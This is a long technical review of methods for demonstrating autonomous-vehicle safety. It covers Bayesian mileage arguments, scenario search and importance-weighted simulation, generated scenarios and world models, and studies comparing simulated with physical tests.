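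A full prior assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates, and hardly anyone can justify so much detail. A driving record with few or no failures also does little to correct a bad prior. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues extended to self-driving cars, the assessor gives only the probability that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal, and a floor below which the rate cannot go because some failures, such as a burst tyre, are always possible. Infinitely many priors fit both statements, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the final claim.

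Their theorem shows that this worst prior puts all its probability on two failure rates. If the test produced no deaths, one is the engineering goal and the other lies just above the rate that the company wants to claim. The assessor therefore supposes that the car either only just meets its goal or is only just bad enough to make the claim false. This is the worst case because a slightly bad car is the hardest kind to detect by driving.

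For example, suppose a company aims to make its car a hundred times as safe as human drivers, and an assessor is 90 per cent confident before the road test that it has succeeded. The company only wants to claim that the car is as safe as human drivers, with 95 per cent confidence. The assessor's odds start at 9 to 1 and must reach 19 to 1, so the driving has to multiply them by 19/9. With p for the human rate and ε for the engineering goal, the distance is:

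n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles

That distance is a quarter of RAND's 275 million miles. If the assessor is 10 per cent confident beforehand, the odds have to rise from 1:9 to 19:1, which takes 476 million failure-free miles. The two methods give about the same distance when the assessor starts at roughly 50 per cent confidence.

The prior accounts for the entire reduction in required driving. In the favourable example, 69 million miles of driving only raise the assessor's confidence from 90 per cent to 95, and an assessor who started at 95 per cent would need no driving at all. The argument therefore depends on whether anyone can honestly be 90 per cent sure, before road testing, that a car is a hundred times as safe as a human driver.

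Zhao and colleagues think the confidence could come from the separate safety subsystem. If it is simple and contains no machine learning, engineers can verify it by conventional methods and look up how often similar systems verified the same way later turned out to have faults. Failure-free simulation could add to this confidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) includes the method and also says that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the testing to a feasible amount. But a proof that the subsystem brakes whenever the sensors detect an obstacle does not show that they will detect the woman in the yellow raincoat. Zhao and colleagues say that finding support for strong enough prior beliefs needs more research.

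Under this method, if the assessor's only belief is that the car probably meets its engineering goal, no amount of failure-free driving can support a claim that the car is better than that goal.

In the example, a single death raises the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, by the same theorem. The increase is this large because the assessor has not ruled out that a good car might be almost perfect, with a failure rate close to the floor of one death in 10¹⁵ miles. A death would be nearly impossible with such a car, so in the worst case it is strong evidence that the car being tested is a bad one. A company with evidence that even good cars sometimes have fatal crashes could argue for a higher floor and a shorter distance.

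Looser safety targets take much less driving to demonstrate. If a farm or factory vehicle is allowed one failure per thousand miles, an assessor who is already 90 per cent confident that it meets a target ten times as strict needs fewer than a thousand failure-free miles, compared with about 3,000 under the classical formula.

### New cities, new versions and doubts about the test

Zhao and colleagues extended the method to a car that moves to a second city or receives a new version of its software. Suppose the car has driven the 69 million miles in the first city without a death. If the assessor is certain that the second city is no more dangerous for the car, it needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure, it needs another 19 million. At 80 per cent it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required. The requirement can be higher in the second city because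 the assessor has no direct belief that the car meets its engineering goal there, only a fairly weak belief that the city is no more dangerous than the first.

Beyond a certain point, more failure-free driving in the first city increases the distance needed in the second. An extremely long clean record suggests that the first city is exceptionally easy for the car, which makes it more likely that the second is harder. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a change of season. It weights the evidence from after the change and combines it with the earlier record, again assuming that the new conditions are probably no worse.

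Doubts about independence are harder to overcome. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who suspects that successes and failures come in runs. A long series of successes could then mean that the tests were too easy or that the test oracle missed some failures, and more successes of the same kind cannot rule this out. For a system simple enough to be free of faults, confidence levels off. An assessor who is 70 per cent sure that there are no faults and 5 per cent suspicious that outcomes come in runs can never be more than 0.70/0.75, or about 93 per cent, confident, however long the test continues.

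Nobody expects a self-driving car to be free of faults. As it accumulates miles without a failure, confidence in its safety rises at first but eventually falls, because even a very good car should have a fatal crash at some point in tens of billions of miles. A perfect record over that distance starts to suggest a fault in the test. Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures can eventually leave an assessor more confident than none would, because they show that the test can detect failures and that the failures do not cluster. Each failure still greatly increases the required distance.

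The driving record also needs enough detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by staying passive when it should act. When a log records only that a failure occurred, an assessor who tries to make up for the missing detail with cautious assumptions can still be overconfident in the monitor.

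## What tests in simulation find

A company that cannot drive hundreds of millions of miles can instead choose the situations its car meets, which engineers call scenario-based testing. They can stage a scenario on a closed track, but they run most scenarios in a simulator, where a collision hurts nobody and they can repeat an event, such as a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, ten thousand times.

### Replay and reaction

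The simplest simulated test is replay, in which engineers feed sensor data from a recorded drive to a new version of the software and see what it would have done. This works as long as the new version drives much as the old one did. Suppose the recorded car slowed for a merging van and the new version doesn't. The van still pulls in at the same time and place, because the recording fixes its movements, and a real van driver might have avoided any collision that follows. *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) leaves out such tests because they quickly become unrealistic once the car departs from its original path. The robotaxi company Waymo takes a similar view in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), which compares replay to stepping into a video in which the traffic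 takes no notice of you.

In a closed-loop simulation, software also controls the other road users, who react to what the car does. The simulator calculates everyone's position and what the car's sensors would detect. The driving system sends back steering and brake commands, the simulator moves the car, and the other drivers respond. This repeats many times a second. If the car brakes for a van, the driver behind may brake too or fail to, so the result depends on how closely the simulated drivers resemble real ones. Some simulators also skip the sensors and give the planning software a perfect list of objects. This takes much less computing but cannot reveal perception errors, such as misreading a raincoat.

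A closed-loop test also needs an oracle that can detect bad driving when there is no collision. Waymo uses a learned "critic" to search its road miles and tens of billions of simulated miles for unsafe, unlawful or uncomfortable driving. The critic can evaluate situations that no written rule covers, but because it is also a learned system, it may fail in the same situations as the driver it evaluates.

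Engineers describe a scenario at three levels of detail. A functional scenario is a sentence, such as "a pedestrian crosses in front of the car". A logical scenario turns the sentence into parameters with ranges, for example a walking speed between 0.5 and 2.5 metres a second. A concrete scenario gives every parameter an exact value, which the simulator needs to run it.

### Searching for the worst crossing

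In a hypothetical test, a car travels along a street at ten metres a second, or 36 kilometres an hour. A cycle lane runs along the kerb, so the car's path lies between three and five metres from the kerb. The tester varies the pedestrian's speed and her head start, which is the time between her stepping off the kerb and the moment the car would reach her crossing line. The tester doesn't know that the software takes 0.7 seconds to react to a pedestrian and then brakes at five metres per second squared, so the car needs 17 metres to stop.

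A search program runs a first batch of combinations spread across both ranges. It scores each run by how far short of the pedestrian's line the car stops, and gives a collision a worse score the faster the impact. Then it takes the worst run so far, changes the values a little, and runs the new combinations. These are five of its runs:

| Head start | Her speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 seconds | 1.5 m/s | The car stops 13 metres short |
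| 2.0 seconds | 1.5 m/s | The car stops 3 metres short |
| 1.8 seconds | 1.5 m/s | The car stops 1 metre short |
| 1.6 seconds | 1.5 m/s | The car hits her at 11 km/h |
| 2.0 seconds | 2.0 m/s | The car hits her at 16 km/h |

The program reached the collision at 1.6 seconds by shortening the head start step by step. A car that braked at eight metres per second squared would have stopped in about 13 metres, so the engineers may decide to let it brake harder. The last run, with the jogger, is more surprising because a walker with the same head start had three metres to spare. The log shows that the software briefly mistook the jogger for a cyclist, which delayed it by half a second. Nobody had asked about joggers, but the search found the fault because the pedestrian's speed was one of the parameters. It could never have found the problem with the yellow raincoat, because clothing colour was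 not a parameter.

The 32 papers that Zhong and colleagues reviewed use many methods for choosing the next run. Evolutionary algorithms generate new scenarios from the most dangerous ones. Bayesian optimisation estimates statistically which scenarios are dangerous and tests those. Reinforcement learning trains another road user by trial and error to cause a crash. Some searches look only for collisions for which the tested car is responsible, because a search for the worst score may otherwise find crashes that no driver could have prevented.

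Real scenarios have more than two parameters. Chandra Shekar and Arab (2025), in *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe crossings by pedestrians and cyclists with five: the car's speed, the other person's speed, the angle of approach, the distance and the moment of appearance. They divide these into 7, 5, 8, 9 and 6 values respectively, which makes 15,120 combinations. They report 100 per cent coverage after just over 1,000 runs, meaning that every value of every parameter had come up at least once. Nine well-chosen runs could have done this. At most, 1,000 runs can cover about 7 per cent of the combinations. They also report having tested 87 per cent of the combinations they had identified as high-risk, which is a more useful figure only if they identified the right combinations.

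### Dangerous traffic, weighted back to normal

This kind of search finds failures but doesn't show how often they would happen. If the car hits the jogger in half of the last hundred runs, that is because the program was searching for ways to make it hit her. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) aimed to build a simulation that would produce crashes quickly and still give a crash rate for ordinary traffic.

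Feng and colleagues began with a traffic model built from recordings of real drivers. In their test environment the surrounding cars follow this model almost all the time, but at selected moments a neural network makes one of them do something dangerous, such as cutting in. The network was hard to train because nearly all traffic is uneventful and carries no information about crashes. They therefore deleted the uneventful moments from the training data, which in one training task removed 99.3 per cent of the time steps. The network then learned to cause crashes, whereas an identical network trained on all the data did not.

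To get back to ordinary traffic, they used importance weighting. Suppose that drivers in a certain position cut in once in 10,000 opportunities, and the network makes them do it once in ten. The test environment contains a thousand times too many of these cut-ins, so a crash that follows one counts as a thousandth of a crash. If the crash took two such manoeuvres, the weights multiply and it counts as a millionth. Over n test runs, the estimate is:

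crash rate ≈ (1/n) × the sum of P(x)/q(x) over all runs x that ended in a crash

P(x) is the probability of that run's events in ordinary traffic, and q(x) is their probability in the test environment.

The main simulated experiment used 400-metre drives on a two-lane highway. The car crashed in 3.2 of every thousand drives in the dangerous traffic and in 1.6 of every ten million in the ordinary traffic. Weighting counted the average crash in dangerous traffic as roughly a twenty-thousandth of a crash, and the two rates then agreed within the precision of the experiment. To estimate the rate to within 30 per cent, the researchers needed 190 million drives in ordinary traffic but only 91,000 in dangerous traffic. This cut the simulated distance from 76 million kilometres to 36,000, a speed-up of about 2,100 times. For 25-kilometre trips, the speed-up was about 940 times. The researchers also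 drove a real car, running Autoware, among virtual traffic on two test tracks. The estimate settled after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary traffic. The paper's claim of a speed-up of up to 100,000 times comes from this comparison.

These speed-ups are measured against simulated traffic, and they apply to rare crashes of kinds that the traffic model already contains. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the result from their model of ordinary driving. If real drivers do something that the model gives zero probability, it is missing from both environments, and weighting the results cannot correct for that. The study also varied only the road layout and the movements of other vehicles, not weather or roadworks. In the track tests, the other cars were virtual, so the real car's sensors had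 no other cars to detect.

The same group later built a broader simulator, *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), which added pedestrians, cyclists, construction zones and a library of "adversities". Each adversity has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver less than 20 metres behind a car that is at least 5 metres a second slower may fail to brake. The group tested Autoware's planning software in about 6,000 runs, giving it perfect information about the objects around it, and estimated 4.2 crashes per thousand miles, about 2,000 times the human rate.

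Sun and colleagues say that TeraSim uncovers "unknown unsafe events". In one example, a car cut in front of the Autoware vehicle, which braked to a complete stop. The other car drove away, Autoware started moving again very slowly, and an inattentive driver behind ran into it. The designers had written both the cut-in and the inattentive driver into the library, but nobody had scripted them one after the other. By combining these two known dangers, the simulation found a weakness that a list of single scenarios could have missed.

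### When scenarios beat miles, and when they don't

Some of the researchers behind the conservative Bayesian method have asked what a pile of scenario results can support. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, propose to measure the probability of failure per scenario, which is the chance that the car fails in a situation drawn at random from its operational profile. If testers divide all driving into types of situation, the overall figure is:

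θ = θ₁ × Op₁ + θ₂ × Op₂ + … + θₙ × Opₙ

Here θ₁ is the chance of failure in a situation of the first type, and Op₁ is the share of driving situations of that type. Suppose pedestrians step out in one situation in 500 and the car fails in one of every thousand such cases. These situations contribute two failures per million situations overall. Lane changes might make up a tenth of all situations and go wrong once in 100,000, which adds one failure per million. If the testers picked the worst cases within a type, as a search does, they have to reweight those results to match the normal mix of cases before using them in the sum.

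The formula explains why finding more bugs does not always make a car much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years of operation. A search might find dozens of such faults and still miss one that causes failures often.

They then compare scenario-based testing with ordinary driving, which they treat as a random sample of situations. To illustrate their result, suppose there are 100 types of situation and testers can run 10,000 tests. The car has a single fault, which shows up in 1 per cent of the situations of one type. Scenario testers don't know which type, so they run 100 tests of each.

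| Share of driving that belongs to the faulty type | Chance that scenario tests find the fault | Chance that random driving finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 in 5 | 63 per cent | almost 100 per cent |

In the top row, random driving encounters the faulty type about once in the whole campaign, so scenario testing does much better. In the bottom row, random driving encounters that type 2,000 times, while scenario testers spend 99 per cent of their budget on other types and have a 37 per cent chance of releasing a car that fails in one of every 500 situations. In this simplified model, the two approaches perform equally well when the faulty type makes up its equal share of driving, here 1 per cent. If scenario testers can guess where the fault is, they can improve their odds by running more tests of that type or searching within it. Zhao and colleagues conclude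 that neither approach is better in general.

The model assumes perfect repairs, as the heavy-tail example did. Zhao and colleagues argue that a team should stop testing when the estimated remaining risk is as low as it is willing to accept. Full coverage of a list of scenarios is a poor reason to stop, because coverage measures what the testers have tried and cannot be converted into a crash rate. To estimate the remaining risk, the team needs the operational profile, which changes with every new road and set of roadworks, and evidence that the simulator matches the real world. The types in the model's sum must also cover all driving, because leaving one out sets its risk to zero even though it has its own share and failure rate.

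### Scenarios from language models and world models

Since 2025, much of the work on this problem has gone into generating scenarios that people would not have the time, or perhaps the imagination, to write. Chandra Shekar and Arab, for example, use a language model to turn a structured description of a hazard into a program for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Of 200 generated scenarios, 94 per cent had no syntax errors and about 92 per cent matched the description. The hazards come from a conventional hazard analysis, so the language model saves time coding tests for dangers that someone has already identified.

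Do, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SPHINX*, argue that a language model's general knowledge of dangerous traffic may have little to do with the weaknesses of a particular car. A collision alone also reveals little about the weakness behind it, since one car may crash because it recognised a bus too late and another because it saw the bus and didn't brake. Their program examines the driving network to find which parts of the image it relied on, how uncertain it was and how steadily it steered. A model that handles both images and text turns this into a written diagnosis, and a language model then alters the scenario to target the suspected weakness. Do and colleagues report that retraining on these scenarios made several driving systems more robust than retraining on scenarios from existing generation methods did. Because the process starts from the system's behaviour in simulated drives,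 it is best suited to exploring scenarios similar to those where a failure has already begun to show.

Other generators learn from recorded driving, which contains few dangerous situations. In *Emergency Lane-Change Simulation*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched a German dataset of more than 110,500 vehicles for emergency lane changes and found 520. They trained a network on these to generate more, then used the generated lane changes to steer an attacking car in the CARLA simulator.

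A driving world model is a neural network trained on video to generate what a car's sensors would record next, given what the car does. Waymo (2026) introduced one in *The Waymo World Model*, built on Genie 3, a general model that Google DeepMind trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. It generates lidar data as well as camera images. Engineers can change a scene by typing a prompt, rearranging the road users or sending the car down a different route. The demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant, snow on a street lined with palm trees, a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, and a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture. Waymo's fleet had never recorded many of these, so the model extends what a company can simulate. The announcement does not report how many failures the simulations revealed.

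Evidence on whether generated video is useful is easier to find for single, well-defined gaps. *M4World* (2026) adapted its model with a few clips of a truck hauling trees. When the model's synthetic clips were added to the training data, a perception system found more of these trucks and did about as well as before on ordinary scenes. By contrast, *Xiaomi Auto World Model* (2026), which can generate video of tigers and horses on the road, includes scores for how closely its video resembles real video. A good score means the video looks real, but a tester also needs to know whether the car's reaction to a generated tiger indicates how it would react to a real one.

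Many generated failures are uninformative. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, sorted 1,219 dangerous-looking events from TeraSim runs. They accepted 230 as valid failures of the driving system and another 299 as valid close calls. The other 690 (57 per cent) were artefacts, such as an emergency stop caused by a break in the simulated map. When they picked 100 events to cover the widest range of conditions, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts, because broken simulations are varied too. Two rounds of labelling on 141 events matched exactly only 41 per cent of the time. The differences were mostly over which failures were duplicates, and the artefact labels matched.

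Cui and colleagues also tried a simulator that generates camera images. It completed 174 of 180 five-second runs, but only 130 of 180 runs that were meant to last 7.5 seconds. A team that counted every run it requested, including those that weren't completed, would therefore overstate how much it had tested.

### Circumstances nobody foresaw

A search covers only the space someone has parameterised, as the raincoat example showed. Supporters of learned generators can reply that a network trained on real driving isn't limited to a short list of parameters. It can combine anything in its training data, in proportions nobody chose, and a model like Waymo's can also draw on videos unrelated to driving.

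Published examples show that generators can produce scenes that a company's cars have never recorded. This helps with edge cases, which depend on what the data contain. The examples give less support for finding unanticipated circumstances, because someone who prompts a generator for an elephant has already thought of that possibility. People also chose the seven families of rare scenario in the synthetic driving set described in *Cosmos 3* (2026), and cut-ins make up a third of that set. *M4World* notes that engineers usually define long-tail cases one at a time. The rear-end collision in TeraSim comes closest to a discovery, though it was surprising only in the order of two familiar events.

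A generator running without prompts might produce something nobody had thought of, but a reviewer or a program would have to recognise that it could really happen. That is difficult when more than half of the dangerous-looking events may be artefacts. For example, a construction worker walking off with a stop sign could easily look like a rendering error. Reviewers who discard whatever seems implausible will tend to discard the unforeseen cases first.

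Stopping rules have a related weakness. Cui and colleagues would end a campaign when new runs stop adding valid coverage and new kinds of failure, which happened after 66 runs in one family of scenarios. By then the generator is producing little that is new within that family, but real roads may still present many situations it hasn't produced.

A car may also fail to handle a situation that its developers foresaw. Three months after Waymo published its simulation of a flooded cul-de-sac, it recalled about 3,800 robotaxis because some had failed to avoid standing water, as the Chinese outlet 具身研习社 (2026) reports in *世界模型在自动驾驶应用，为什么卡在施工道路？*.

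Researchers could test the stronger claim directly by training a generator only on data from before a certain date, letting it run without prompts, and checking whether its output includes the kinds of incident that surprised engineers after that date. They would also have to count the artefacts, since a generator that produces enough nonsense will eventually match almost any incident. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

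## The same tests in simulation and on physical vehicles

In the hypothetical search for dangerous crossings, the simulated car hit a jogger at 16 kilometres an hour. Before the engineers change the software, they need to know whether a real car would have hit her too. The reality gap is the difference between what happens in a simulated test and what happens in the same test with a real car.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research, describes two kinds of error that the gap can cause, false confidence and false alarm. False confidence means that a car passes in simulation but would fail in reality, for example because the simulated rain is too thin to obscure a pedestrian. A false alarm is a simulated failure that would not happen to the real car, so engineers waste time on a fault in the simulator. False confidence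 is the more serious error because it can put a dangerous car on the road. To find out how common either error is, researchers have to run the same test in simulation and on a real car.

### A pedestrian who hesitates

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the same tests in simulation and on a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ running an early 2019 version of Baidu's Apollo. The car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian stepped into the road, hesitated and walked on. The team built a digital copy of the test site, GoMentum Station in California, from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs. A search program then varied how long the pedestrian waited before setting off, how far she walked before hesitating and how long she hesitated. On the track, a motor pulled a jointed dummy across the road on a low platform.

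The team counted a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre. Of 1,294 simulated tests, 2 per cent were unsafe. The team picked seven tests to repeat on the track. Two had been unsafe in simulation. Two were "robustly safe", meaning that tests with similar settings were also safe. Three were "marginal", meaning that they had passed but tests with similar settings had failed.

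| Test | Rating | Smallest distance in simulation (metres) | Smallest distance in each track run (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Unsafe | 2.23 | 2.06 (collision), 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 |
| F2 | Unsafe | 1.91 | 2.44, 3.24, 1.58, 2.24 |
| M1 | Marginal | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 |
| M2 | Marginal | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 14.38, 8.05, 8.48 |
| M3 | Marginal | 5.85 | 1.94, 6.36, 5.73 |
| S1 | Robustly safe | 5.45 | 2.79, 8.50, 7.85 |
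| S2 | Robustly safe | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 |

Five of the eight track runs of F1 and F2 were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the dummy. Only one of the 15 runs of the other tests was unsafe. If the six unsafe runs had been distributed at random over all 23, the chance of at least five falling on F1 and F2 would have been less than 1%. The simulation therefore helped the team find dangerous tests.

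The simulation was a poor guide to any single run. In M3, the minimum distance was 5.85 metres in simulation, larger than in one of the robustly safe tests, but it fell to 1.94 metres on the track. The team had reason to be wary of M3 only because it had also looked at the neighbouring tests. Neither of the robustly safe tests failed, but one run of S1 came within 30 centimetres of the limit. Five runs without a failure are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

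Because most simulated tests pass, even a low rate of false confidence can leave most of the unsafe cases undetected. If the track results held for all 1,294 tests, about 16 of the 26 that failed in simulation would be unsafe on the track, and so would about 85 of the 1,268 that passed. The figure of 85 is too high, because the team chose the marginal tests for being close to failures. But even if only 2 per cent of the passing tests were unsafe in reality, the simulator would have missed about 25 unsafe cases and found about 16.

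Some of the gap came from the track equipment, because the platform could not start automatically at the right moment and someone had to start it by hand when a countdown ran out. Fremont and colleagues also list GPS errors, sparser simulated lidar data and different computers as possible causes. To remove the timing errors, they simulated four of the track runs again, five times each, using the dummy's actual movements. Averaged over a whole run, the real car's path was still roughly four to six times as far from the simulated paths as the simulated paths were from each other. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not model a slight uphill slope correctly. The five simulations of each run also differed from each other. The simulator was deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

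The team replayed its logs to see why the car had behaved unsafely. In the collision, Apollo failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the remaining four, the planner switched back and forth between giving way and going first. Most of the unsafe runs were therefore planning failures, which test engineers consider easier to simulate, but the collision was a perception failure.

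### Hundreds of laps on a small track

Testing a full-size car is slow. At GoMentum, about eight people needed half a day to set up one scenario and another half-day for around 25 runs. Stocco and colleagues ran far more tests with a car one-sixteenth of full size, which drove at walking pace around an indoor track 11 metres long. They tested three networks that steer from camera images to keep the car in its lane. Each network drove one lap in simulation and one on the real track under each of many image distortions, such as blur, fog, noise and low contrast.

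In these 285 pairs of laps, the physical car left its lane 206 times and the simulated car 197 times. The physical car's failures were more severe. In 191 laps it ran off the track and could not get back, compared with 152 in simulation. Although the total numbers of failures were similar, results often differed within a pair. They were equally severe in 58 per cent of the pairs, worse on the physical car in 27 per cent and worse in simulation in 15 per cent.

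The pattern was different for adversarial images, which contain small changes calculated to fool a particular network. In 36 pairs of laps, the physical car never did worse than the simulated one, and in 16 it did better. The simulated car failed in 32 pairs and the physical car in 22, so ten of the simulated failures were false alarms. Stocco and colleagues think the noise in real camera images weakens the attack.

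The disagreements are hard to interpret for two reasons. The physical and simulated cars ran different versions of the network, one trained on real images and the other on simulated ones. The team also drove only one lap per condition in each setting, so some of the differences may be due to chance. In the GoMentum tests, five runs of M2 on the same track varied by 11 metres.

Stocco and colleagues also tried using each network's uncertainty to choose which simulated tests to repeat on the physical car. They estimated uncertainty by running the network several times on the same image, with random parts of the network switched off, and measuring how much its answers varied. Of 86 conditions that the car had passed in simulation, it failed 25 on the real track, a false-confidence rate of 29 per cent. The 42 conditions with higher uncertainty included 21 of those failures, whereas 42 picked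 at random would have included about 12. A team that tested only the 42 high-uncertainty conditions would have run about half as many physical tests and missed four failures, in all of which the car left the track and did not return.

### Good scores on recorded drives

In the same experiment, the networks' steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and on the physical cars, but the cars' positions on the road were not. A team that compared only steering angles would have missed this difference and concluded that the simulator was accurate.

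Many developers similarly evaluate driving networks by feeding them images from a recorded drive and measuring how far their steering differs from the human driver's. This is cheap and safe, and the images are real, but as in any replay, the network's steering doesn't affect the next image.

Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a range of networks to drive around simulated towns and compared their errors on recorded data with how well they drove. The errors were weakly related to driving performance. Two networks with the same average error could drive very differently, and one with a very low error could drive terribly.

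Two networks with the same average error on a recording can drive differently. Suppose each sets the front wheels half a degree wrong in every image. The first errs to the left and to the right at random, so its mistakes largely cancel out and the car wobbles slightly. The second always errs to the left. At ten metres a second, a typical car would then be about 1.4 metres off course after three seconds if nothing corrected it, which is enough to put it in the next lane.

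*Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) also found that tests on recorded data were too optimistic, because errors that seem acceptable one image at a time can add up to a safety violation. In both that study and its earlier version, *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (2019), all the closed-loop driving took place in a simulator.

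*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated the comparison on longer and more complicated simulated routes and found an even weaker link. The paper gives two reasons besides the build-up of small errors. First, recorded drives are almost entirely uneventful, so a network can score well and still fail in the few seconds that matter. Second, the usual error measure ignores the surroundings. Moving into the left lane and moving into the right lane may be equally far from what the human did, even if one lane is empty and the other has a car in it.

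Two studies got better predictions of driving quality from recorded data, though both started from a low baseline. Codevilla and colleagues added images from side-facing cameras, which resemble what the car would see if it had turned off course. Aich and colleagues gave more weight to errors on images where the network was uncertain. This improved the correlation with simulated driving by more than 13 per cent over earlier measures, and by even more on a small radio-controlled car that they drove along pavements.

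### Putting real parts into the test

Recorded images are real, but they do not change with the car's actions as simulated images do. Several methods try to combine both advantages by replacing some parts of a simulation with real ones.

The simplest method keeps the test fully simulated and uses real measurements to calibrate it. Engineers record how rain weakens a lidar beam or how a car slows down on a given surface, and adjust the model until it gives the same values. The 2026 survey found 28 studies that model sensors, half of which model lidar. Another 41 used image generators and similar tools to make simulated scenes or sensor data look more realistic. Studies usually support their calibration by showing that the simulated data resemble the real data, which does not show that the car will behave the same way. A calibrated model may also be wrong in conditions where nobody took measurements.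 In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a simulated copy of a small car. The copy turned 14 per cent too tightly to the right and 45 per cent too tightly to the left, and they suspect that its makers had calibrated it on right turns.

In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the car's control computer or one of its sensors is real, and everything else is simulated. Engineers can check whether the software runs fast enough on the computer that will run it in the car, which matters because timing was one of the suspected causes of the gap at GoMentum. The method doesn't test the tyres or brakes, and it tests the camera only if the camera is the real part. Only six studies in the survey used a real controller in this way to narrow the gap.

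In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a complete car with real steering, brakes and tyres drives on an empty track or on rollers while its software receives simulated sensor data. A tracking system reports the car's movements to the simulator, which updates the virtual scene. Feng and colleagues ran track tests of this general kind, in which a real car drove among virtual traffic.

In mixed-reality testing, a real car drives on a real track while a program inserts virtual cars, pedestrians or obstacles into the data from its camera and lidar. Only the inserted objects are simulated, so the car can "hit" one without damage.

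The 2025 experiment compared these last two methods with pure simulation and with ordinary physical tests. The small car had to follow a lane and avoid obstacles in two rooms. It ran either a camera-based network that did all the driving or a conventional system that detected obstacles by lidar. In three of the six combinations of software and course, the car passed every run with all four methods. The table gives the failures in the other three.

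| Software and course | Fully physical | Fully simulated | Vehicle in the loop | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, harder course | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar system, harder course | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The top row is a false alarm. The network was trained on real images, and the simulator's plainer pictures apparently caused errors. The second row shows false confidence with the same network. The real room had a background that was new to the network, and the simulated room did not reproduce its effect. Because a simulator like this one can overstate errors in one room and understate them in another, engineers cannot correct for it by adding a fixed safety margin.

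The third row is also a case of false confidence, and this time the team could trace the cause. When it gave the planning software the true positions of the obstacles instead of the lidar's detections, the physical car passed all eight runs, as the simulated car had. The failures had come from perception, and they didn't appear in simulation because the simulator supplied clean lidar data.

Using a real vehicle reduced errors in the car's path by more than 90 per cent in the movement tests, although braking distance was slightly less accurate than in pure simulation. It improved the results of the driving tests much less, because the sensor data were still simulated. Mixed reality matched the number of physical failures in every combination, which is encouraging, but the numbers are small, and four failures in eight runs could come from quite different underlying rates. The inserted objects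 were also less accurate further away. With two obstacles 1.6 metres from the car, the real and inserted obstacles overlapped by only 29 per cent in the camera image. The team expects similar problems, of a different size, with full-size cars and better simulators.

In a closed-course test with dummies, such as the GoMentum runs, the car, its sensors, the road and the weather are real, and only the other road user is artificial. The manufacturer designs these dummies to look like people to a car's sensors, but a learned system might still respond differently to a dummy than to a person. The dummy also follows a programmed path, so it won't jump back as a person might on seeing the car creep forward.

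### Matched tests and changed verdicts

The 2026 survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues gives some idea of how much of this research addresses the tester's main concern, whether the car would have passed in reality. They started with 4,195 publications and kept 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to narrow it, of which 179 try to narrow it. Many studies (132) compare simulation directly with reality, but the "reality" is often a set of recorded images.

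The studies most often measure sensor data or perception (107 studies), followed by the car's speed and path (96) and the physics of the vehicle (37). Only 34 report safety outcomes such as collisions or near misses. Sixty-one studies cover at least two of these four subjects, and three cover all four.

Even a study that covers all four may not show that a particular difference changed a verdict. Researchers would have to trace its effect from the sensor data through the car's behaviour to the pass or fail. A more realistic image may not change how the car drives, while a delay of a few hundredths of a second can turn a pass into a fail if the car only just stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data how many studies do this tracing. They want researchers to publish sets of paired tests with counts of all four outcomes: passes in both simulation and the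 physical test, failures in both, passes only in simulation, and passes only in the physical test.

Seventy-six of the studies used full-size vehicles, most often to examine how the vehicle moves, but paired counts of passes and failures for full-size cars are still hard to find. The 23 runs at GoMentum used one junction, one kind of crossing and software that is now more than seven years old. A false-confidence rate from those runs, or from a shoebox-sized car, can't be applied to a present-day robotaxi and its maker's own simulator. The companies may have much better figures, but nobody else can check them unless they are published.

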